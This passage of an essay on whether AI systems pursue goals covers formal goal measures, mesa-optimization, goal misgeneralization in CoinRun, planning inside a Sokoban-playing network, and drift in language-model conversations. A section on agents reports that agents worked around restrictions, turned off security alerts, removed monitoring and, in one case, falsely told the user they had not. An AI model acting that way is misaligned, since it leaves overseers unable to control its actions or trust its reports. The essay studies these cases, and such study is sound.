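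Combining the two approaches may help. MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure has a weakness because it reflects only the conditions in which the system was observed, and they suggest that applying it under altered conditions might fix this. Suppose half of all trials have a ridge in front of the cheese or the dip, and the mouse still succeeds 90 percent of the time. Its score stays at 0.53 bits. The ball reaches the dip in every trial without a ridge and in none with one, or half the time overall, so its score falls from 1 bit to 0. The mouse now ranks above the ball, as it should. But if only one trial in ten has a ridge, the ball reaches the dip 90 percent of the time and ties with the mouse, so the ranking depends on how often we add a ridge.

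### Any behaviour fits some goal

The ball also regains its full score if we change its goal from "reach the dip" to "end up on whichever side the floor beside the ball slopes toward". It does this in every trial, with or without the ridge, and so scores 1 bit.

This is a case of a more general objection. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* explains that, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out, any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a mouse wanders left, left, right, left for no reason, we can write a function that gives 1 to exactly that series of moves and 0 to every other, and the mouse will have maximised it. If such functions count as goals, everything has one, and we learn nothing by saying that a system has a goal.

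Some people reply that a goal should be simpler than a plain record of the behaviour. Specifying one arbitrary series of 20 left-or-right moves takes 20 bits, and a utility function that rewards only that series takes at least as many, so it is no shorter than a list of the moves. "Get the cheese" is equally short whether the mouse makes 20 moves or 20,000. This requirement excludes the aimless mouse but not the ball, because "reach the dip" is no longer than "get the cheese". The review discusses another reply, which is to define goals in terms of concepts that the system itself has. That would exclude the ball, but we would first need a way to find out what concepts a system has.

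As a third approach, MacDermott and colleagues let the researcher decide which variables a goal can be about. If we score the aimless mouse only on whether it gets the cheese, we can't use a function that rewards its exact moves. They acknowledge that any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. They also note that a system may score low because the researcher left out the variable it was pursuing. Their measure does rule out the zero reward that Abel and colleagues used, because a goal under which all outcomes are equally good predicts behavior no better than a coin toss and so always scores 0.

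The causal test also depends on the choice of variables. If we leave "gets the cheese" out of the model and keep only the mouse's position, we will conclude from Kenton and colleagues' method that the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. They accept this, and say that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the choice of variables. To use the method, somebody must also label which parts of the model are events, such as where the cheese is this time, and which are rules, such as how often it is on the right. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse counts as an agent if we treat the cheese's position as governed by a separate rule that can change, but not if we treat the position only as something the mouse observes. The result changes even though the mouse is the same, which is a serious defect in a test meant to discover agents.

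### Which cheese?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues against objective measurement largely on the grounds that a goal can be described more or less finely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese. It may want to eat the cheese now, to claim it now and eat it later, or to stop being hungry. In the corridor, all of these goals predict the same moves.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that this happens in practice. They used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top and a wind that blew toward it. They calculated the best policy for reaching a goal area, then made the area larger. When the goal was one square, the policy scored 37.8 for the goal it was built to pursue. When the area extended four squares along each of two edges, the score fell to 18.9, because a large target is easier to hit by accident. But when they used a neural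 network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, they found one that scored 35.4, higher than the true goal they had chosen themselves. The policy always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so its behaviour looked like the pursuit of a smaller goal.

We can test whether the mouse is after something yellow by putting cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that an observer who can design any environment could in principle identify an agent's goal this way, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent is perfectly rational and fully informed. A mouse that mistakes the sponge for cheese would mislead us about its goal. But whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, it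 still differs from the ball in that it will climb the ridge.

Other arguments in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* are less convincing. In one example, a corridor contains no cheese, so all strategies are equally good. The paper objects that the measure of MacDermott and colleagues makes every mouse there goal-directed toward the missing cheese, though it concedes in a footnote that the score is actually 0. The real problem, as with the empty mousehole, is that a mouse searching hard for cheese and a mouse just wandering about both get 0. MacDermott and colleagues would say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the mouse has none.

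Another argument involves two mice competing for one piece of cheese. Each has to guess what the other will do, including what the other guesses about it, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This limits the measure's use, but it doesn't show that competing mice lack goals. The paper acknowledges that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

The paper also offers an experiment as evidence against looking for goals inside a system. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because networks with very different weights can do the same thing, and the weights may be the wrong place to look. Arghal and colleagues instead examined a language model's internal activity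 while it worked on a task, and decoded some information about the model's surroundings and goal.

### Newer measures

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry about interpretation by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because every score is relative to a stated list of candidate goals. This is a fair defence of such measures, and it would be enough to justify comparing two mice on the same goal. But it doesn't determine which goals belong on the list, so it cannot exclude the ball.

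*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes a broader score with five parts: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. It leaves further validation to future work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the purpose part tests whether a system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. Like putting a ridge in the corridor, this goes beyond predicting what the system does when left alone. However, the lowest level for purpose is for purely reactive systems with no representation of a goal, so an evaluator must already know that the ball has no such representation before placing it there.

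A trained network's weights usually stay fixed after training, so Kenton and colleagues would not in general call it an agent. But a network with fixed weights can still adapt if its input shows the rules. For example, if a picture of the corridor shows a floor that runs backwards, the network may step away from the cheese on the first trial. It might work out where each step would lead, or it might have met that picture in training and stored the right response. More trials with new pictures would help distinguish these explanations, though nobody can try every picture. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm could reveal which outcomes it is directed toward, even in untested conditions.

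## A Sokoban-playing network: looking for search inside

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a warehouse worker has to push boxes onto marked squares. The worker can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the level is lost, even if the player doesn't notice for another fifty moves. A player who always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will often block the next box's path.

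In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained neural networks to play Sokoban using only rewards. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) repeated the training with the best of these designs. Each level was a ten-by-ten grid with four boxes, four targets and a wall around the edge. The network lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking one off, and gained 10 for finishing. After two billion steps it solved 99.3 percent of ordinary levels it had never seen and 76.6 percent of harder ones.

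Programmers write the search routine of a traditional chess program, so they know it is there. The Sokoban network started with no search routine, no program for predicting the results of moves and no solved examples, so if it searches, it learned to do so from reward alone. With only 1.29 million weights, it is also small enough to be a good candidate for the reverse-engineering that MacDermott and colleagues suggested.

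### A definition based on algorithms

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) popularized the question of whether trained networks search. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for a network. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*.

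A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the reward used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, so a bottle cap does not qualify, however well it keeps water in. A torpedo and a swimming bacterium do not qualify either, because they correct their course without comparing options, though most people would say that both pursue something. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search makes a system pursue a coherent objective, but they admitted in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Finding search in a network would therefore show how the network reaches its goals, but failing to find it would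 not show that the network has no goals.

### Running past the coin

Nobody had an example of a mesa-optimizer in 2019, and some of the best-known early experiments on learned goals looked mainly at behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agents became good at getting it. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

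In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of them, while a program that just cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.5 percent. In one level, the agent had the coin in plain view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

Langosco and colleagues found evidence against both the coin and the end wall as the agent's goal. The agent had seemed to seek the coin in training and the wall in the test. Their agents had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent ran straight through and kept going right. Its actions didn't follow the critic's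 estimates, even though those estimates looked very much like an objective.

A few habits, such as running right and jumping over obstacles, might produce all of this without any search. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They also compared agent and device descriptions of a policy that always walked to the goal's old position on a small grid, and the comparison gave a 99.99 percent probability that the policy was an agent. That may be the right description of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain what produced it.

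The failure was fairly easy to prevent in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in it. These remedies work only if somebody has already thought of the difference between coins and walls.

More recently, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents pursue when their training isn't designed to settle it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, most of them new. They gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.7 percent of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object in an untested pair the agent would reach more often. Many of the agents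 had trained on two goals in succession, and they often kept valuing what they had learned to value first. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In one of the 2021 experiments, however, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, so such preferences seem to depend on the details of the experiment. The scores describe the agents' behaviour, and even when an agent's choices are very consistent, it may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

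### Reading the plan

Two groups used *probes* to find out what the Sokoban network contains. A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Probes suit this network unusually well because each of its layers keeps a separate set of numbers for every square of the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each prediction used only the network's activity for that square. Similar probes trained on the board itself, as a control, did far worse. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they usually joined into routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. A similar probe by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90 percent of box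 moves 50 steps before they happened.

This shows that the network's activity contains information about its future moves, but not that the network uses that information. Similarly, a commuter's umbrella is good evidence about the weather forecast, but taking it away won't change the forecast.

So Bush and colleagues tried changing the plan. They built 200 levels, each with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the activity pattern their probe associated with "never" to the squares of the short route, then added the pattern for the desired direction to the first square of the long route. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the worker took the long route in 98.8 percent of trials, and in a second set of levels it pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random patterns of the same strength succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent, respectively.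 Since they marked a direction on only one square, the network had to fill in the rest of the long route itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues made similar changes in difficult levels not designed for the purpose. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction 49.3 percent of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have jammed a box. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without jamming the box, the figure rose to 82.5 percent. If they stopped interfering halfway through a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

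Together, these results are strong evidence that the network has a plan and acts on it. But a system can have a plan without searching for one, just as someone who has memorised the way to work may never have considered another route. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore reserve the word "search" for generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their expected results and picking the best.

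### Walking in circles

Extra time before the first move also helps the network. Processing the opening position six more times raises its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percent. In the levels it can solve only with this extra time, it otherwise pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The network sometimes gains extra time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and giving the network six steps to compute before its first move removes about three quarters of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced many of its circling steps with standing still. The plan, as measured by the probe, improved by 0.96 percentage points per step while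 the network was circling, and by 0.60 at comparable moments when it wasn't.

Bush and colleagues found that the two abilities develop together. They tested copies of the network saved at intervals during early training, and the better a probe could read the plan from a copy, the more that copy gained from extra time.

Extra time helps any process that approaches its answer gradually, including some that have no options to consider. The network's improvement with extra time therefore doesn't by itself show that it is comparing options.

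### A memory that runs downhill

One such process is a *Hopfield network*, named after the physicist John Hopfield, who described it in 1982. It consists of simple units, each with a value of 1 or −1, and a connection of some strength between every two units. Suppose that nine units stand for the squares of a three-by-three picture, with 1 for black and −1 for white. To store one picture, we set the connection w between two units to 1 if their squares have the same colour and to −1 if they differ. The network's energy is

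E = −½ Σ w_ij x_i x_j,

where x_i and x_j are the values of two different units and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The stored picture has an energy of −36. With one square wrong the energy is −20, and with two wrong it is −8.

The network repairs a damaged picture one unit at a time. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the connection between them, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new value, or keeps its old value if the total is zero. If two squares are wrong, the energy falls from −8 to −20 and then to −36, where it stays. The network restores the picture if up to four squares are wrong, but with five or more wrong it settles on the negative, with black and white reversed. The negative also has an energy of −36.

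This is like a marble in a bowl with two hollows. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, also describes the memory as a stable state, the damaged cue as a starting point and recall as a path between them. A larger network can have more hollows. For random pictures, the limit is about 0.138 pictures per unit, so a network of 1,000 units can hold about 138. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that recalled pictures differ from the originals by 1 or 2 percent below that limit, and that interference destroys the memories above it. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) adds that crowding also creates stable states that match no stored picture.

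A Hopfield network, which only recovers pictures already stored in its connections, would do quite well on the tests that the Sokoban network passed. A probe could often predict the final picture from early activity, changing enough units could make the network recall a different picture, and the picture improves with more steps. The Sokoban network's results are therefore compatible with it recognising a type of position and settling into a stored response.

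Running downhill doesn't rule out search either. In the 1980s Hopfield and David Tank set the connections of such a network so that shorter delivery routes had lower energy, and it settled into fairly short routes that nobody had stored. *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* draws on the same combination of network and problem. So to tell whether the Sokoban network searches, we need to know whether it settles among alternatives it has constructed for the current level.

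### Competing routes

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating plans and choosing the best. They found one plan at a time and no sign that the network gave rival plans different values. The extra time the network needed on a level also had little to do with how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a group that included several of the same researchers, largely reversed this conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They read the network's activity and weights directly instead of relying on probes. Each layer has 32 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. They found that 59 of the 96 channels hold pieces of planned routes. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square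 will go right. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 percent when they erased 37 route channels chosen at random.

The weights show how the routes grow. One set of weights starts short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets. Another extends them one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and does so more strongly in a straight line than around a turn. When a route runs into a wall or other obstacle, negative activity travels back along the route and erases it, leaving room for another. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first and then one died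 out. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

This is much better evidence of search than the probes had provided. The network's stored responses are its rules for extending and erasing routes, which are the same in every level. It uses these rules to build more than one new route in each level and discards the worse ones before it moves a box.

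Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. I think the question is less settled under the exact wording of the 2019 definition, because it isn't clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. The reward penalises every step, but the activity in the route channels doesn't record how long a route is. The network favours short routes mainly because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

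Lightning reaches the ground in a similar way. A discharge branches downward through the air, and the first branch to connect carries the main current. We wouldn't normally say that lightning searches for a route. In the Sokoban network, though, the routes compete in activity that represents the squares of the board, while the boxes stay where they are. A bad route therefore wastes only time, whereas a bad branch of lightning has already burned through real air. That seems to me a better reason to call the network's process a search than whether there is a formula for the score.

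The search is still limited. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final part of the 2024 version so that it could handle bigger boards, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however much time it had. In 2025, making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a 40 by 40 level, which is good evidence that the researchers had correctly identified what those weights do.

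### Plans that probes invent or miss

The Sokoban studies also show how a probe can mislead. A probe predicted the worker's own direction reasonably well, scoring 72.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. But when Taufeeque and colleagues used that probe to change the worker's direction, they succeeded only 7.1 percent of the time. They later traced part of the problem to channels that vary with the plan without contributing to it, which the probes had used along with the real route channels.

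A probe with enough capacity and a full description of the board could also learn to solve Sokoban itself, and its predictions would then reveal nothing about the network. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their probes tiny and comparing them with probes given only the board. When Arghal and colleagues looked for plans in a language model moving through a grid, they made their decoder predict all the steps at once, so that it couldn't use its prediction of the first step to work out the second.

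Interventions can also mislead. Random patterns made the Sokoban worker take the long way round in more than a quarter of trials, so a researcher without that comparison would have given the probe too much credit. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, applies six kinds of interference and warns that an effect that appears with only one kind may be a side effect of it.

Researchers can just as easily miss a plan. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes an experiment on mice that were waiting to make a movement. During the wait, neural activity on both sides of the brain predicted which movement the mice would make. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, the pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the wait ended. Someone who silenced only one side might have concluded that its activity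 didn't matter. If a network keeps its plan in two places, erasing one copy could mislead researchers in the same way.

By 2026 researchers were using these methods to study much narrower questions in models with more than 20,000 times as many weights as the Sokoban network. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked at how language models prepare the rhyme in a couplet. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing that activity with activity from a different couplet also changed the rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect at the line break, but it did change the rhyme when made at the last word of the first line. Researchers using only probes would have concluded that all three models had a plan at the line break.

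In the rhyme study, researchers knew where the rhyme would go, and in the Sokoban studies, they could use a map of the board inside the network. They have no comparable guide for an agent that writes software or answers email, because nobody has a list of the steps it might be considering. If a probe finds no plan in such an agent, the plan may not exist, or the researchers may have probed for the wrong thing. A 2024 search of the Sokoban network, for example, missed competing routes that were there.

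## Language models: drift and persistence

A language model is a neural network that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token from the text so far, and a program then picks one, usually with some randomness. When two models take turns to talk, the transcript so far determines the probabilities of everything they will write next, so their conversation is a dynamical system whose state is the transcript. The transcript only gets longer and so never returns to an earlier state, which is why researchers look for convergence in something simpler, such as the topic or style of the latest reply.

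The same models also work as *agents*, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software, and some agents keep going when they meet an obstacle. So the same kind of system can both drift toward an outcome nobody chose and persist until it reaches one somebody asked for. It is often hard to tell from a transcript which has happened.

### Two Claudes in conversation

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on its new model Claude Opus 4. Its researchers had connected two copies of the model and given them almost no instructions beyond remarks such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most conversations had reached themes like cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis (one conversation contained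 2,725 spiral emojis) or empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without intentional training. About 13 percent of conversations reached it within 50 turns even in automated safety tests that gave Claude specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones. In one of these conversations, Claude began by planning a clandestine network and ended by writing Zen-like verse.

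When the researchers let the copies of Claude end the conversation whenever they liked, the copies did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual part. This is some evidence that they weren't trying to reach it, since a system pursuing a goal would not stop short of it just because it was allowed to. The evidence is fairly weak, because Claude may have learned to end conversations politely whatever its other goals are.

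Some other models do something similar. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations between two copies of each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite settled into spiritual or symbolic messages within the first half. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that the attractor comes from the way dialogue unfolds and not from anything special about one model. That seems too strong, since three of the seven models mostly did not reach it under the same conditions.

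The end state also varies among Claude models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 percent of conversations), the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about half), and "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46 percent).

### Why conversations drift

Scott Alexander offers the best-known explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and Alexander thinks this made it "kind of a hippie", with a slight bias toward talking about consciousness and bliss. When two copies talk, each responds to the other's bias and adds its own. If every reply were 10 percent more spiritual than the last, the 30th would be about 17 times as spiritual as the opening remark. This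 growth is like the coffee equation with a negative k. But there is a limit to how spiritual a message can be, so the growth eventually stops and the conversation stays at that level.

If this is right, models with different leanings should end up in different places. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that they do. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that captures its meaning and style. Early replies were similar across models, but each model's final replies formed a separate cluster. The clusters also appeared when the copies had no assigned sides, and when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with different random choices.

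One of their findings counts against the simplest version of Alexander's explanation. After every turn, they asked each model how much it agreed with the statement under discussion. Models that weren't assigned sides each settled at their own level of agreement rather than becoming more and more extreme. So amplification may apply to a conversation's tone but not to opinions.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) suggests another cause. Single models prompted to keep attending to their own processing reliably reported subjective experience, so a partner may be unnecessary for such talk. Two copies with no task may end up discussing consciousness because they have little to discuss except themselves. This would explain their choice of topic better than it explains their gratitude.

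### Knocking a conversation off course

An attractor should also survive small disturbances. Kaplanski (2026) tested this in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, using a simpler process in which GPT-4o-mini repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps. Kaplanski inserted passages that seemed to belong in the text and checked which of several groups of similar texts each run ended in.

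Even with no insertion, two runs from the same beginning ended in different groups about 35 percent of the time, because tokens were chosen at random. Inserting 400 tokens, or about 300 words, raised this to about 67 percent. The insertion therefore added about 32 percentage points, and an experimenter who ignored the undisturbed runs would have overestimated its effect by a factor of about two.

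Many runs moved away and then came back. When the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion permanently pushed 36 percent of runs out of their original group. When it kept the whole text, the figure was about 50 percent, and a 1,500-token insertion raised it to between 75 and 80 percent. With the 12,000-character limit, the inserted passage had usually dropped out of the text by the end of the run, which explains at least part of the recovery. Coffee recovers from a top-up in much the same way, as the extra heat leaks away. A torpedo distracted by whales recovers differently, even if its path looks the same, because it turns back when it detects the ship.

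### Building towers

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) studies persistence at a task. It defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from skill, because a weak model that fully uses its capabilities is more goal-directed than a strong model that does not.

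The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. In other tasks, it had to either plan or build two towers of nearly equal height. During building, one action in five went wrong at random, and the program sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The hardest task combined measuring, planning and building.

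To find out what each model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues also tested it on the parts of a task separately. The score is

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower averaging 15 centimetres, and the tallest two reach 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough on its own to average 17.2 centimetres but actually averages 16.1. Its score is (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.5.

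Most of the eight models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below the maximum of 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. The most common problem was taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. One measurement of a 9-centimetre block is typically off by 0.9 centimetres, which is about the average gap between neighbouring heights among five blocks. Averaging nine measurements would have reduced the error to 0.3 centimetres.

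A marble would get the highest possible score on this test, because its only ability is to roll downhill and it always uses that ability fully. This doesn't undermine the study by Everitt and colleagues, who apply the score only to systems that accept a task as input, but it does mean that a high score can't show that a system has a goal.

They found a similar ambiguity in their own data. They had hoped to use the number of measurements as a second sign of motivation, but weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. A model that measures a block 50 times may be very conscientious, or it may be stuck in a loop, which is a form of drift, and the number of commands doesn't show which.

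### Agents that went around a restriction

By 2026, agents were working on real computer systems, and too much persistence had become a concern as well as too little. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The same month, OpenAI described two cases of its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent repairing a program turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages, which was about a different job. Another agent, moving a program to a new system, removed its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.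 Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not consider these incidents its most severe.

OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Over-persistence would mean that the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks and treated the monitoring as one more detail to deal with. They would still be pursuing a goal, but the goal would be to complete the repair or the move rather than to escape oversight. This explains the removal of the monitor better than the denial, unless the agent was also persisting in making its work look finished. "Benign" can describe only the motive, because the security team gets no alerts whatever the agent was trying to do.

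### Four tests

One way to tell drift from pursuit is to block the usual route. Everitt and colleagues made a tower of blocks collapse partway through the task and let the model choose whether to rebuild it. How much the models rebuilt roughly matched their scores on the other tasks, except for the Gemini models. Arghal and colleagues put GPT-OSS-20B in a small maze with a locked door between it and the goal square. In all 100 trials, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. The prompt had explained what keys and doors were for, but the model still had to work out the detour in each maze. None of the conversation studies tried blocking the route to spiritual bliss, which would mean something like forbidding the usual words and seeing whether the copies found others.

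Researchers can also move the end state. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their mazes, or swapped the start with the goal, and the model did about equally well each time. It hadn't just memorised a direction, but a ball also follows a dip that has moved. The end state of a conversation can move too. When Ko and Geiping paired different models in debates, each usually ended partway toward where its partner would have ended when debating a copy of itself. On average, GPT-4.1 nano went about two thirds of the way and Claude Haiku about a quarter.

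Changing the reward is more informative, because drift should continue whether or not it is rewarded. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking based on some of them predicted about 94 percent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, translations and other texts for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Three language-model judges compared entries without knowing which outcome a win would fund.

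If the rankings had worked as goals, the models should have written better entries for outcomes they ranked highly, but those entries won only 51.2 percent of the comparisons, no better than chance. The models had room to improve, because entries written after a plain appeal for effort won 76.8 percent. The sponsor could also affect the writing, since entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent against entries with no sponsor. These harmful causes had an effect even though they were no more believable than the idea that an essay would save someone's life, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement for highly ranked outcomes.

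The experiment is evidence against treating consistent choices as hidden goals, but it doesn't show that models lack goals when they work as agents. Repeating the job in OpenAI's second case with a reference version that includes the monitoring would be a closer test. If the agent keeps the monitor, it was probably trying to match the reference. If it removes the monitor anyway, over-persistence becomes a much worse explanation. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

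The last test is to find an internal representation of the outcome and alter it. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. The reconstructions were blurry but placed the goal near its true position. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one, so the model may have been heading for the wrong place instead of wandering. Some of that agreement must be chance, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them are good.

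They then replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze with the goal or starting square in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it answers. Replacing everything the model has computed about a maze is much like showing it another maze. Unlike the experiment that altered the Sokoban network's plans, this one therefore doesn't isolate a representation of the goal that steers behaviour. The conversation studies included no such test, so Claude may represent spiritual bliss in advance and head for it, though the evidence doesn't require that explanation.

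### Whose goal is it?

If an agent is pursuing a goal, that goal could belong to the prompt, the model, or the character the model is playing.

Everitt and colleagues' block world experiment suggests that the prompt can set a model's goal, since the models built one tall tower or two equal ones depending on what they were asked for. The prompt works much like the set speed in a cruise control. It can also weaken a model's pursuit of the goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse after reading "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". It did better after encouragement, though still well below its ability.

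But the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the tendency to persist comes from the model even when the goal comes from the prompt. Models can also be drawn to things nobody asked for. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door from their maze but left the key, GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of trials. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key, it picked up the key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress.

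The argument for the character starts from how models are trained. According to Lopez-Sola and colleagues, training on a huge range of human writing teaches a model to imitate many characters, and further training selects one of them, a helpful Assistant. On this view, the Assistant wants to finish the repair, and it produces the spiritual talk when it has no one to assist. Small changes of role do have effects. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, entries by models addressed as "world-class" won 61.2 percent of comparisons with entries by models addressed as "skilled".

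But a role in the prompt doesn't simply replace the model's own standards. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told models that they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes. The models refused more requests, including many harmless ones, even though one might expect such a character to be less scrupulous. This suggests that a model can have dispositions that its current role doesn't explain, just as an actor playing Romeo will leave the stage if the theatre catches fire. Someone could reply, however, that these dispositions belong to the Assistant underneath the role.

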